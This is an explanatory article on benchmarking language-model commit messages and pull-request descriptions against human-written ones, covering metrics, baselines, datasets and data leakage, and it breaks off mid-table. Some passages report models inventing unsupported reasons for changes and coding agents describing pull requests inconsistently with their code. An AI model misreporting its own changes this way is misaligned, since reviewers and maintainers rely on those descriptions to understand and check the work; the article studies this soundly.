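# Benchmarking Language-Model Explanations of Code Changes Against Human-Written Ones

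## What is being compared when a model and a person describe the same code change?

Programmers who change software usually attach a short text explaining the change to others. Until recently, people almost always wrote these explanations. Language models now write a large share of them, both for changes made by people and for changes made by models. Benchmarking the models' explanations means measuring how accurate and useful they are and comparing them with the ones people write. The comparison is awkward because human explanations are often terse, and because the person who made a change knows things about it that the code does not contain.

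### Commits, diffs and pull requests

Most software projects keep their code in a version-control system, a program that records successive states of the files so that people can return to any of them. In Git, the most widely used one, each saved state is called a commit, and the text stored with it is the commit message. According to Git's glossary, the system stores states rather than changes. Git therefore computes the diff, the record of lines added and removed, by comparing two states. The diff shows exactly which lines differ but does not record why they were changed.

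On GitHub, which hosts many such projects, a developer who wants to bring changes into the main code opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines this as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, a separate line of development, into another. A pull request may contain many commits. Its title and body make up the pull-request description, which reviewers read alongside the diff and the results of automated tests. Commit messages and pull-request descriptions differ in length and scope but serve much the same purpose, so "description" can refer to either.

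Reviewers are the first to read a change description. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* tells authors to describe the problem and its effect on users, then explain the change in plain English so that a reviewer can verify that the code behaves as the author intends. Later maintainers read the same text with less context. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* (a CL, or changelist, is a proposed change) warns that hundreds of people may read a description over the years, some of them searching the history with only a faint memory of what they want. Others are tracing a fault, often with `git bisect`, which repeatedly halves the history to find the commit where the fault appeared. They have never seen that commit before, and its author may have left.

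### One change and four messages

Here is an invented example. In a billing program, the function `fetch_invoice()` requests an invoice from a server. The old version waited up to 5 seconds for an answer and, if the request failed, tried once more. The new version waits up to 30 seconds and does not try again. In the diff, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```diff
 def fetch_invoice(invoice_id):
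-    try:
-        return server.get(invoice_id, timeout=5)
-    except NetworkError:
-        return server.get(invoice_id, timeout=5)
+    return server.get(invoice_id, timeout=30)
```

The change has a linked issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests, in which a user reports that large invoices take 20 seconds to render. The old code could not fetch such an invoice, since both attempts gave up after 5 seconds. The developer who repaired it wrote "fix invoice timeout" as the commit message. Three generated descriptions compete with it:

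- Message A: "Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 30 seconds"
- Message B: "fix invoice rounding"
- Message C: "Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 30 seconds because the payment provider slowed down"

### "What" content and "why" content

Researchers usually divide a description into "what" content, which covers the change, and "why" content, which covers the reason for it. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) based this distinction on 46 earlier studies, web pages of advice for developers, and the opinions of 30 experienced open-source developers. About 93% of those developers wanted both kinds of content in every message. The sample is small, but the guides from Google and the Linux kernel also ask for both.

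Message A has only "what" content. The developer's own message has a little "what" and a little "why" content, because it concerns a timeout and the word "fix" implies that something had been failing.

Deciding whether a message has a "why" takes some rules. Tian and colleagues did not mark down a message such as "fix typo a->an", because anyone can infer the reason. They also counted a link to an issue as "why" content, though they acknowledged the objection that links go stale. Under that rule, the developer could have supplied the reason just by adding the issue's number. The kernel's guide is stricter and requires contributors to summarize the relevant discussion as well as link to it.

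"What" content is difficult in its own way because a change can be described at different levels. *CAMGen* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a real commit that added support for a particular way of partitioning data to Apache Hudi, a data-storage project. Given the diff and information about dependencies in the code, a language model produced "Refactor partition config options and fix instant write logic". This message lists edits that are in the diff but omits the new feature, which was the point of the commit.

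A careful reader can recover most of the "what" of a change from the diff, but the "why" is mostly absent from it. Tian and colleagues observe that a developer's intent exists only in that developer's mind until someone writes it down. Sometimes a linked issue records that intent. In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, Ren, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the linked issue along with the diff, and human raters who examined a sample of 50 commits found the resulting messages clearer for both models. However, in *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) cite research that found no linked issue for 62.9% of commits. In their own tests, language models conveyed more "what" than "why", which the researchers attribute to how little context the models had.

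So a developer and a model that has only the diff describe a change with unequal knowledge of it. The model can write a fluent reason for the change with no way to know the real one, which the developer may know but not bother to write. In the invoice example, the issue explains the longer timeout, but neither the issue nor the diff explains the removal of the retry. Only the developer could have explained that, and their message, "fix invoice timeout", does not.

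### Truth, completeness, brevity and usefulness

A description can be good in one respect and bad in another, and four qualities are worth keeping apart.

The first comparison is whether each message is true. Message B is false because no line of the diff touches rounding. This kind of mismatch between a description and the code is called a message-code inconsistency. Message C is harder to classify. Its first half is correct, but neither the diff nor the issue mentions a slow payment provider. The provider may have slowed down, but on the available evidence the reason is an unsupported claim, and a reviewer who believes it may look for the wrong problem. *LLMs for Commit Messages* (Trigui and Al-Khatib, 2025) lists invented reasons among known errors and gives the example of a model that justifies a change as a "security fix" without evidence.

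When a description and the code disagree, the code may be wrong. In *SubmittingPatches*, the Git project's guide for contributors, Hamano argues that authors should write down what they wanted to achieve so that later developers can repair the code if it does something else. A model that works from the diff alone has no separate record of the intention to check the code against, so it will tend to describe a bug as though it were intended.

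Message A is true but incomplete. It doesn't mention that the change removed the retry, which matters because requests that fail from a momentary network fault are no longer tried again. Readers don't expect a description to mention every edited line, so calling something an omission requires judging which parts of the change are significant.

The more complete a description of a code change is, the harder it is to keep short. Google asks for a short first line that can stand alone in a list of changes, with the detail in the body below it. Early generators favored completeness over brevity. In *On Automatically Generating Commit Messages via Summarization of Source Code Changes*, Cortés-Coy, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues asked 23 developers about the output of their tool ChangeScribe. The developers judged that 84% of the messages lacked no essential information, but that only 25% were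 concise.

Usefulness depends on who is reading and why, so it does not follow from the other three. The developer's three words are enough for a colleague searching the history for "timeout", but they are little help to a reviewer, who would want to know about the retry. Someone investigating a sudden rise in failed downloads might read message A, see nothing about retries, and skip the commit responsible.

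Published rating scales divide these qualities differently. Xue and colleagues had people rate accuracy, integrity, readability and applicability. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another set, from a generator called OMG: comprehensiveness, rationality, conciseness and expressiveness. In that set, "rationality" means the quality of the explanation for the change, and there is no separate score for truth. A rater who asked only whether the explanation was logical could give message C a high mark, since a slow provider is a sensible reason to lengthen a timeout.

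### From templates to coding agents

The earliest generators filled in templates. ChangeScribe compared the structure of a Java program before and after a change and turned each difference into a stock sentence, so its output listed added methods and clauses at length but could do little to explain the reason for the change. *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation* (Jiang, Armaly and McMillan, 2017) treated the task as translating diffs into English. It trained a neural network on diffs and the first sentences of commit messages from 1,000 popular Java projects, and the output tended to be either very good or very bad. Results from NNGen, a retrieval method, then showed how much of that success came from repetition. NNGen finds the most similar earlier diff and reuses its message, and *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours*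 (Etemadi, 2020) reports that it outperformed the neural translators while being simpler and faster. Hybrid systems combined retrieval with generation, and researchers began to use models pretrained on large amounts of code. Large language models, which came next, need only a prompt and the diff. Xiong and colleagues recount that much recent work looks for other material to add to the prompt, such as related code, past commits or issues. Coding agents go further by using a model to edit the code, open the pull request and write its description with little human input.

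*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate, from more than 120,000 repositories, that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) show that over 40% of that month's pull requests on the site began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. For these changes, there may be no developer who wrote the code and remembers why. The request to the agent shows what a person wanted only if that person spelled it out and someone kept it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent's description the primary channel through which human reviewers learn about the change, so its accuracy matters more than it would if reviewers could ask the author.

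### Three families of evaluation

Most published evaluations use the developer's message as a reference and score the generated description by its similarity to that message. BLEU, the most common metric for this, counts the short word sequences that the two share. The method is easy to run and repeatable, but any fault in the reference affects the scores, so a benchmark built on the invoice commit would give higher scores to descriptions that resemble "fix invoice timeout".

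The second family of methods relies on judgement, with human raters scoring descriptions or choosing between them. More recently, researchers have prompted language models to do the same, as model judges. Judges may still use a reference. Zeng and colleagues note that in several early studies, people rated how close a generated message was in meaning to the developer's. In later studies, raters judged the message against the change itself, which is called reference-free evaluation.

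The remaining family measures the effect on readers. Researchers can give people a change with or without a description, or with descriptions from different sources, and record how long a review takes, which faults the reviewers catch, or whether a maintainer finds the commit that broke something. This comes closest to what descriptions are for, but it is also the most laborious. Zeng and colleagues tabulate how the developers of sixteen generators evaluated their work. Thirteen computed BLEU and eleven asked people for ratings, but the table has no column for effects on readers.

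Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often test whether a cheaper metric agrees with them, usually with rank correlation. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings match, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. A metric with a high rank correlation with human ratings therefore puts descriptions in roughly the order that people would, even if its scores are on a different scale.

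All three families also need a baseline for the generated description to beat, which can be the developer's original message, an improved version of it, or no description at all. Message A looks impressive beside "fix invoice timeout", but it would look thin beside a message that included the retry and the 20-second rendering time.

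## How good are the descriptions that developers write?

Estimates of how common messages like "fix invoice timeout" are depend on which projects are sampled and what counts as a fault. In one of the most careful counts, Tian and colleagues chose five popular Java projects: Spring Boot, Apache Dubbo, OkHttp, JUnit 4 and Retrofit. They collected the English commit messages up to February 2021, dropped those written by tools, and randomly sampled 1,649 messages by 339 developers.

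Two of the researchers independently sorted every message by whether it contained both "what" and "why", only "what", only "why", or neither. They discarded 52 commits that bundled several changes, which left 1,597. Their labels agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1), and they settled the 66 disagreements in meetings.

On average across the projects, 56% of messages described both what changed and why, 28% described only what changed, and 12% gave only the reason. Another 65 messages had neither, including single words such as "Polish" and phrases such as "Loader changes", which indicates only where something changed. The widely repeated figure that about 44% of commit messages need improvement comes from the 56% average. The share of messages with both ranged from 42% in one project to 82% in another.

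To validate the labels, Tian and colleagues wrote to 958 experienced contributors to popular Java projects. Thirty replied, and each labeled four messages. Their labels matched the researchers' in 102 of 120 cases, or 85%. This agreement is reasonable support for the labels, although the 3% who replied probably care more about commit messages than most developers do. The disagreement on about one message in seven also suggests that judging whether a message is adequate is partly subjective.

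### How developers express the reason

Tian and colleagues then studied the wording of 252 messages that they had classed as saying both what changed and why. To say what changed, 57% named the changed item, such as a method or class, and about a quarter described the new behavior instead. The reasons were more varied. Some messages gave more than one reason, so the shares below add up to slightly more than 100%.

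| How the message conveys "why" | Share of the 252 | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Implies that the change is needed | 29% | A benefit, a convention, or an earlier commit that left work undone |
| Describes a problem | 28% | How an error arises and whom it affects |
| Gives no reason | 19% | Typo fixes, tidying, new tests, version numbers |
| Cites a requirement | 18% | A user's need, or code that has become obsolete |
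| States a goal | 9% | The defect to remove or the improvement to make |

Developers' descriptions varied with the kind of work. The message described the problem in 46% of bug fixes, while 34% of messages for tidying and similar improvements gave no reason for the change.

Nearly a fifth of these "good" messages don't explain why the change was made, because the researchers didn't require a reason when they considered it obvious. They had also set aside 19 of the 271 messages they first sampled, because the only "why" in them was a link to an issue or pull request. If every message had to state its reason in words, the share of complete messages would fall from 56% to about 42%.

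Accepting a link in place of a reason is more debatable than letting a message omit an obvious reason. The linked issue often holds a fuller account than any message could, including the discussion, but the reader has to leave the commit history to find it. Links can also go stale. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* examined links from 23,110 GitHub repositories and found that Google Code, a hosting service that Google shut down in 2016, was one of the most frequent destinations outside GitHub.

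Zeng and colleagues made the opposite choice. Before people rated the messages of 400 commits, the researchers deleted issue tags and web addresses from the developer-written ones, so the raters could not see any reasons given there. If the billing developer had added the issue's number to "fix invoice timeout", Zeng's raters would not have seen it, whereas Tian and colleagues would have accepted it as the "why" for the whole change, including the retry. A benchmark could instead open the link and record which parts of the change the issue explains.

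### Other projects and other years

Older counts look worse, but they mostly measure length. Tian and colleagues report that Dyer, Nguyen and colleagues, who presented a system for searching hundreds of thousands of software projects in *Boa*, counted messages in more than 23,000 projects on SourceForge, a hosting site that predates GitHub. They found that 14% of the messages were empty, 66% had only a few words, and 10% contained normal descriptive sentences. Cortés-Coy and colleagues mention that Maalej and Happel went through more than 600,000 commit messages and personal work notes and threw out 10% as empty, shorter than two words or meaningless.

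*CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a much newer count, based on 63,533 commits in seven programming languages. The commits come from projects that follow Conventional Commits, a format in which each message opens with a type such as "feat" or "fix". A language model labeled the messages by Tian's criteria, and its "why" labels were 97% accurate in a manual check of 500 messages. About 67% of the commits had no explicit "why", roughly twice the share in Tian's sample. This is weak evidence of decline, because the projects differ and Wan and colleagues also removed statistical outliers by length, which would cut the longest messages, the ones most likely to give a reason.

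Islam and Zacchiroli (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages*, offer a better view of change over time. They repeated an earlier study of commits that fix security flaws and extended it to October 2025, covering 50,673 messages in total. Their program searched each message for security terms, such as a vulnerability's identifier, its severity or a word for the flaw, and graded the message by which kinds it found. On GitHub, 43% of the messages were "poor" and 16% were "very poor", meaning they contained no such term. Their totals imply that these two grades covered about 56% of messages up to August 2022 and about 63% of later ones.

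These grades measure how well a message helps someone pick out urgent fixes, not its overall quality. The later figures may also include some messages drafted by language models. Islam and Zacchiroli removed the output of known bots, but that would not remove a model-drafted message that a developer committed under their own name.

Project culture seems to matter more than format. On hosts other than GitHub, including the Linux kernel's own, only 22% of security messages fell in the two lowest grades. Among messages that followed Conventional Commits, 54% fell in those grades, compared with 39% of the rest, and Islam and Zacchiroli conclude that the format alone does not make messages informative. However, the comparison group includes the kernel and other operating-system projects, whose messages are unusually detailed. Across GitHub as a whole, 59% of messages fell in the two lowest grades,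 so the format may do little harm.

Li and Ahmed (2023), in *Commit Message Matters*, also found that message quality fell over time, and that poorer messages were associated with more software defects. According to Tian and colleagues, Agrawal and others found that commit quality declined in five high-performance computing projects.

The connection between message quality and defects is harder to interpret. Li, Faragó and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization is Better than Generation*, write that good messages can reduce defects. But a developer in a hurry might write both a careless change and a careless message, in which case a better message would not prevent the defect. Barnett, Gathuru and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Commit Message Detail and Defect Proneness in Java Projects*, make the more modest claim that detail in the message helps to predict which commits will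 introduce defects. Adding measures of a message's length and content improved the explanation in 43% to 80% of the systems they studied. Detail is therefore useful for identifying risky commits, whatever the cause of the connection.

### Human messages that are wrong

None of these counts measures the rate of false statements. Tian's labels, for example, record whether a message has a "what" and a "why", but there is no separate label for a mistaken message. Two large recent figures look like error rates for human messages, but both are easy to misread.

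Wan and colleagues used a language model to judge 1,000 messages written by developers for "authenticity", which requires that a message mention only changes that are in the code. Only 49.6% passed. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that half of the messages in projects people use every day describe edits that never happened. The same messages passed the tests for redundancy and logic at almost identical rates, 49.2% and 49.4%, which suggests that the judge failed many of the same messages on every test, perhaps because they contained too little to assess. The researchers compared the judge with human reviewers only on 300 machine-generated messages, so its reliability on developers' terse messages is unknown. The same judge passed nearly every message written by a language model.

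The other figure comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025). *CodeFuse-CommitEval* tests whether models can spot inconsistencies between commit messages and code, so the researchers needed human messages that were consistent with their diffs. For each of 50,000 commits, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write a new message from the diff and decide whether it meant the same as the developer's. They discarded the 17,840 (36%) that didn't match as potential errors. But two accurate messages can differ in meaning. "Raise the timeout to 30 seconds and remove the retry" and "fix invoice timeout" could describe the same change without being equivalent, and a message that gives a reason from outside the diff would be especially likely to fail the comparison. Nobody has yet reported how many of the discarded messages are wrong.

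Researchers have found examples of how human-written messages go wrong. *Boosting Automatic Commit Classification Into Maintenance Activities By Utilizing Source Code Changes* (2017) reports, from a manual classification of about 1,100 commits, that some developers wrote "fix" even when the commit referred to a request for a new feature. *A First Look at Conventional Commits Classification* reports that developers' most common difficulty with the Conventional Commits format is confusion over which type to choose. These errors are mild, and a reader who opens the diff will usually notice them.

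Some misleading commit messages are more serious than others. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2018 attack on event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, in which a commit added a dependency with a hidden backdoor for stealing Bitcoin wallet keys. The commit message was deliberately misleading, describing a routine update, and the backdoor went unnoticed for months. More commonly, a commit makes several changes but its message mentions only one, so the message is true but gives the reader a wrong idea of the commit.

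### When a short message is enough

The usual explanation for poor messages is that developers lack time or motivation, and Tian and colleagues add that some may not know what information to include. But a short message is sometimes a reasonable choice. Teammates who have already discussed a problem don't need to read about it again, a one-letter correction needs no explanation, and a project that requires an issue for every change may keep its explanations in those issues. Some messages for security fixes are deliberately vague, since a clear message can alert attackers before users have updated. Islam and Zacchiroli ask developers to stop hiding the nature of vulnerabilities in this way.

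In *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023), two raters labeling messages by hand found many very difficult to classify, mostly because they were so short. They concluded that very short messages are sometimes warranted and that length is only a hint of quality. Wan and colleagues compared a developer's message with a language model's for the same commit and could not tell from their own metrics which was better. The developer's message was precise and reasonable, while the model's covered every affected file and function. They suggest that which message is better may depend on what the project needs.

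It is also unclear how much detail is worth the effort of writing it. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (2026), which reviews two decades of research on commit messages in bug fixing, lists this as one of three main gaps. According to the review, no thorough study has weighed the benefits of following official message guidelines against the drawbacks, or established what an ideal project history would look like. The case for always stating what changed and why therefore rests largely on what developers say they want and on the advice of large projects.

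Still, the argument from shared context weakens with time, because someone running `git bisect` three years later may not have been part of the original discussion. A message that was good enough when it was written can be inadequate for that later reader, so benchmark designers have to decide which reader to score for.

### Terse, vague and false

Some measures of description quality can penalize a description for being short. Gong and colleagues, who looked for inconsistent pull-request descriptions by coding agents, based 30% of their score on whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed. They acknowledge that the score may penalize concise but accurate descriptions. Zhang and colleagues define inconsistency broadly enough to include leaving out part of a change. If a diff fixes an invoice timeout and makes other minor changes, their definition treats both "fix invoice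 timeout" and "fix invoice rounding" as inconsistent, although only the second would mislead a reader about what the developer was working on.

A benchmark can avoid this by counting terseness, vagueness and falsehood separately. Terseness is a matter of length. A message is vague to the extent that it would fit many different diffs equally well, and false if the diff contradicts it. Here are four possible messages for the invoice change:

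| Message | Words | Vague? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fix invoice timeout" | 3 | Partly | No |
| "fix invoice rounding" | 3 | Partly | Yes |
| "invoice fetch: 30s timeout, no retry" | 6 | No | No |
| "Improve the robustness and overall reliability of invoice handling across the billing system" | 13 | Very | Hard to tell |

The longest message is the least informative, and it is so broad that a rater would struggle to prove it wrong. The six-word message covers everything in the diff. A score based on length would wrongly rank the longest message above the six-word one, and it could not distinguish the developer's message from the false one.

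The developer's three-word message identifies the problem but would fit several fixes, such as a longer limit, more retries, or a faster way to render invoices. That may be all a colleague who has read the issue needs to know about the timeout, but they still wouldn't learn that a retry was removed. A rater should therefore record that the message is short, true, partly vague, and missing one significant change, and let whoever sets the benchmark's weights decide how much to penalize each flaw.

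## Which human description should a generated one be measured against?

Anyone who tests a model on the invoice commit has to decide what to compare its output with. The developer's message, "fix invoice timeout", is one of at least six candidates, and the comparison would measure something different with each.

### Six baselines

| Baseline | For the invoice commit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
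| Original message, as found | "fix invoice timeout" | Is the generated text better than what the developer left? |
| Originals filtered for quality | Most filters would drop this commit | Does the model match developers who took some care? |
| Expert's rewrite with full context | "Allow 30 s for invoice fetches, since large invoices take 20 s to render. Stop retrying failed requests." | Does the model match a careful, well-informed writer? |
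| Several independent references | Rewrites by three or four people | Does the model's text fall within the range of good messages? |
| Diff with no message | The five changed lines | Does a description help at all? |
| Trivial automatic summary | "Update fetch_invoice()" | Does the model add anything that a simple script could not? |

The original commit message is the usual choice because public repositories contain millions of them. It is also the right choice for a team deciding whether to use a generator, since the alternative is whatever its developers write now. But when the original message is poor, a better description can score lower. *CommitBench* (Schall, Czinczoll and de Melo, 2024) gives the example of a commit that replaced a call marking a position in a buffer with one that returns to it. The developer had written "modify the testcase". One model produced "Correctly reset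 the reader index in PlainTextMessageCodec" and another produced "modify the codec". The second message scored higher because it was closer to the developer's wording.

Filtering removes references like that one, but it also removes their code changes, so the benchmark covers only commits whose authors wrote a certain kind of message.

An expert's rewrite is the most demanding baseline, provided that the expert's "full context" includes what the developer knows. If the expert can't ask the developer why the retry was removed, the rewrite may omit the reason, and a model could match it without giving the reason either.

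Two experts would also word the same message differently. Schall and colleagues note that a commit often has more valid messages than a sentence has valid translations, yet datasets usually supply only one. Several references per commit would show how much good writers differ. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Commit Message Generation*, Tsvetkov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024) obtained them by having experts edit a model's drafts, though such references may inherit some of the model's wording.

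The last two baselines need no human message. To use the bare diff, researchers have to run an experiment with readers. A trivial summary takes much less work and guards against the real danger of praising a model for something easy. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models*, tested five generators on commits in five programming languages. NNGen, which only reuses old messages, performed best on average.

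### What a win is worth

Message A, "Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 30 seconds", would probably beat the developer's three words and lose to the expert's rewrite. Beating the developer's message supports the modest claim that the model left a better record of this change than the developer did. If a model regularly beat rewrites like the expert's, that would support the much stronger claim that a team could let the model write its descriptions without losing anything an informed person would have told them.

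Losing to a weak human description is more informative than losing to a strong one. A generated description that can't beat "fix invoice timeout" is hardly worth generating, but one that loses to an expert's description may still be useful.

The share of wins against original messages also depends heavily on the project. In Tian's sample, between 42% and 82% of a project's messages had both "what" and "why" content. A generator that beat every message lacking either and lost to every message with both would win 58% of comparisons in one project and 18% in another, with no difference in its own writing.

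Model-written commit messages have scored higher than developers' originals in blind comparisons. In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked three people to rate messages without knowing their source. On 50 commits from an older dataset, the developers' messages averaged 3.55 out of 5 for informativeness, and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, averaged 4.08. The developers' messages had been only lightly filtered, so the result doesn't show that the model would have matched a developer who was trying hard.

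### How the main datasets choose their references

Early neural-translation research used a dataset that Jiang and colleagues built from popular Java projects. They removed merges, reversals of earlier commits, and messages that cited issue numbers, then kept only messages that began with a verb followed by its object. This left 32,208 commits. The verb-object filter checks grammar, so a message like "fix invoice timeout" passes. Other researchers later found that about 16% of the messages came from bots or were trivial, and released a cleaned version with 27,144 commits.

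Tao and colleagues built a much larger set, MCMD, from the 100 most-starred GitHub projects in each of five languages. They collected 3.69 million commits, removed merges, reversals and messages that matched known patterns of noise, and sampled 450,000 commits per language. MCMD keeps each commit's project, identifier and date, so researchers can retrieve the surrounding code and separate older commits from newer ones. MCMD does little to ensure that the messages are good, and Schall and colleagues found many of them short and vague.

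CommitBench, the dataset that Schall and colleagues created in response, starts from 23.3 million commits and keeps 1.66 million, or about 7%. Its rules cover more than quality:

- **Licences:** The researchers used only projects under the MIT licence, which allows others to redistribute the code.
- **Bots:** They dropped a commit if the author's or committer's name or email address contained "bot".
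- **Privacy:** They replaced personal names and email addresses with placeholders and deleted lines such as "Thanks to" followed by a name.
- **Length:** They dropped messages shorter than eight tokens, the word fragments that language models process, because such messages usually say too little. About a third of all the commits fell below that limit. They also dropped diffs longer than 512 tokens, which affected more than half of the commits.

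The length limits exist partly because many models of the time could not read longer inputs. They exclude large changes, the ones reviewers most need explained. Schall and colleagues also released a version that allows up to 2,048 tokens. In both versions, they replaced issue numbers and web addresses with placeholders, so a reason given as a link is lost, as it was for Zeng's raters.

Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024), in *Long Code Arena*, chose a small set of large changes. They began with about 172,000 commits that touched Python files. Among other things, automatic filters required messages to have at least two lines and no links to issues or web pages. The two-line minimum alone ruled out 80% of the commits. A classifier trained to recognize good messages removed a few more, leaving 3,260, of which 858 had at least 3,000 characters of changes to Python files. One of the researchers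 read and rated all 858 on a five-point scale. They kept 163, about one in a thousand of the original commits.

| Dataset | Size | Main test of the reference message | Would a message like "fix invoice timeout" qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang's set | 32,208 | Starts with a verb and its object | Yes |
| MCMD | 2.25 million | Not a known noise pattern | Yes |
| CommitBench | 1.66 million | At least eight tokens, not trivial, not from a bot | No, too short |
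| Long Code Arena | 163 | Two or more lines, then a check by hand | No, only one line |

The manual check is the most careful step in any of these datasets, but one of its criteria makes the task easier for models. Bogomolov and colleagues kept a message only if it described all the changes without introducing outside information. The 20-second rendering time in the invoice issue would count as outside information. The set therefore leaves out commits whose messages include something the diff doesn't show, and a model working from the diff should do worst on these. A high score on the 163 commits is good evidence that a model can summarize a large Python change, but little evidence that it can explain why someone made it.

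### Splitting the data by commit, time or project

Generators that learn from examples need separate commits for training and testing. Most early studies divided commits at random, which puts neighboring commits from the same project, some of them near copies, on both sides. Tao and colleagues found that 29% of the test messages in Jiang's set also appeared in its training set. The bot and trivial messages were even easier for Jiang's model, which scored 94 out of 100 on them and 19 on the rest, measured by a version of BLEU that ignores capitalization.

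A split by time trains the generator on older commits and tests it on newer ones, which is how a team would use it. A split by project keeps whole projects out of the training set, which imitates using the generator on a project it has never seen. Tao and colleagues ran all three splits on MCMD. The table shows average scores across five languages for three of the generators, computed with the same version of BLEU.

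| Generator | Random split | Split by time | Split by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen (copies the nearest message) | 17.8 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| PtrGNCMsg (neural, can copy words from the diff) | 16.7 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Jiang's neural translator | 14.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

For the five generators tested, the average drop was 18% to 52% with the split by time and 40% to 67% with the split by project. NNGen was best on the random split, but PtrGNCMsg overtook it on the other two, so a team that relied on the random split would have picked the wrong generator for either realistic use.

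In *Generating Commit Messages from Git Diffs* (2019), van Hal, Post and Wendel reproduced the results of Jiang and colleagues, but the scores dropped significantly when they applied stricter preprocessing. They concluded that commit-message models did well by memorizing certain constructs.

Researchers disagree about whether a split by project is fair. The *ATOM* paper (2019), which introduces a generator that uses the structure of the code, also reports that every model's score fell. It suggests that this split may not suit commit messages, because changes in one project may not occur in others. But any team adopting a generator for a new project faces the same situation, so a low score on this split is evidence of the generator's limits. The objection is stronger against using a project split to predict how a generator will perform after it has learned a project's habits.

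Schall and colleagues argue that the choice of split hardly matters for CommitBench because it draws on about 72,000 projects, compared with 500 for MCMD, but their own results are mixed. Changing the split lowered their strongest neural model's score by 16% (from 0.221 to 0.186) on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Its BLEU score fell by almost half, from 0.053 to 0.028, although both BLEU scores are so low that a small difference is a large percentage. Variety among projects seems to reduce the effect of the split without removing it.

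Large language models don't have to be trained on the dataset, but how it is split still matters if the prompt includes examples. Wu and colleagues found that showing a model the most similar past commits raised its scores by an average of 46% over showing it random ones. If the split is random, some of the example commits may be later than the one being described.

### What the model may have seen already

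Large language models bring another form of leakage, because their training data include a great deal of public code. Bogomolov and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it small for their tasks, arguing that raw repository data do not link the benchmark's questions directly to its answers. That argument is reasonable for some of the tasks, such as writing documentation for a module, but weak for commit messages, because a repository's history stores each change together with its message. Wu and colleagues cite this pairing as a reason to expect language models to be good at the task.

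Leakage could distort raters' judgments as well as similarity scores. A model that has memorized a commit might reproduce the developer's real reason for the change, and a rater would credit it with inferring something that the diff does not contain.

The obvious remedy is to test each model only on commits made after its own training cutoff. Wu and colleagues collected commits from January 2022 onwards because ChatGPT's training data ran to September 2021. But they also tested DeepSeek-V2, which was released in May 2024 and could well have been trained on commits from 2022.

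Leakage is also hard to detect by comparing scores on old and new commits. GPT-3.5 Turbo's BLEU score rose from 18.0 on old commits to 33.0 on new ones from the same projects, though it should have fallen if the model had memorized the old ones. NNGen can't have memorized anything outside its examples, but its score also rose, from 18.0 to 26.9, probably because the newer messages were more repetitive.

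*A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter procedure, designed for coding agents, that would also work for descriptions. It freezes a repository at a chosen date, lets the system gather knowledge only from what existed then, and sets tasks taken from pull requests merged later. The system cannot see later descriptions, review comments or test results. Freezing the repository does not limit what the model learned in training, so the chosen date should also fall after the training data end.

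Models may have written some of the "human" messages in recent commits. But if a benchmark uses commits old enough to be sure that people wrote the messages, every current model could have seen them in training. The solution is probably to pay people to write new messages for recent changes, or to use private code whose owners know who wrote what. Both cost more than downloading public history, and private code is harder for other researchers to check.

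### Why the change has to be the same

A comparison of writers is fair only if both describe the same change, because some changes are easier to describe than others. Suppose people and agents write equally well, both scoring 8 out of 10 on documentation changes and 4 out of 10 on everything else. If documentation makes up 40% of the agents' changes and 10% of the people's, the agents will average 5.6 and the people 4.4.

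In general, the gap between the two averages has two parts:

gap = (agents' score − people's score, both on the agents' changes) + (people's score on the agents' changes − people's score on their own changes)

When agents' descriptions of their own changes are compared with human descriptions of other changes, the gap combines a difference in writing, which a benchmark is supposed to measure, with a difference in how easy the changes are to describe. Separating the two requires human descriptions of the agents' changes. When both descriptions cover the same change, the second difference disappears, and the designer can calculate the gap for each commit and average the results.

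A benchmark also needs to record the information available to each writer and, where possible, match it. In a related task, Sun and colleagues asked models to identify the files that a change would affect. On one project, the strongest model they tested scored 0.30 out of 1 with the briefest task description and 0.81 with the most detailed.

### Agents' pull requests and people's pull requests

The AIDev dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026) is the largest source for comparing agents with people. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. For 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, it also includes commits, diffs, reviews and linked issues. According to Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, 2026), it has 6,618 pull requests by people, from 818 projects, but researchers have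 to download the comments, reviews and commits for these themselves. Projects that ban agents' pull requests are absent.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, used these two groups to compare how well agents and people describe their work. After keeping only text in English, they sampled 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people, and computed three scores:

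| Score | How they computed it | Agents (median) | People (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
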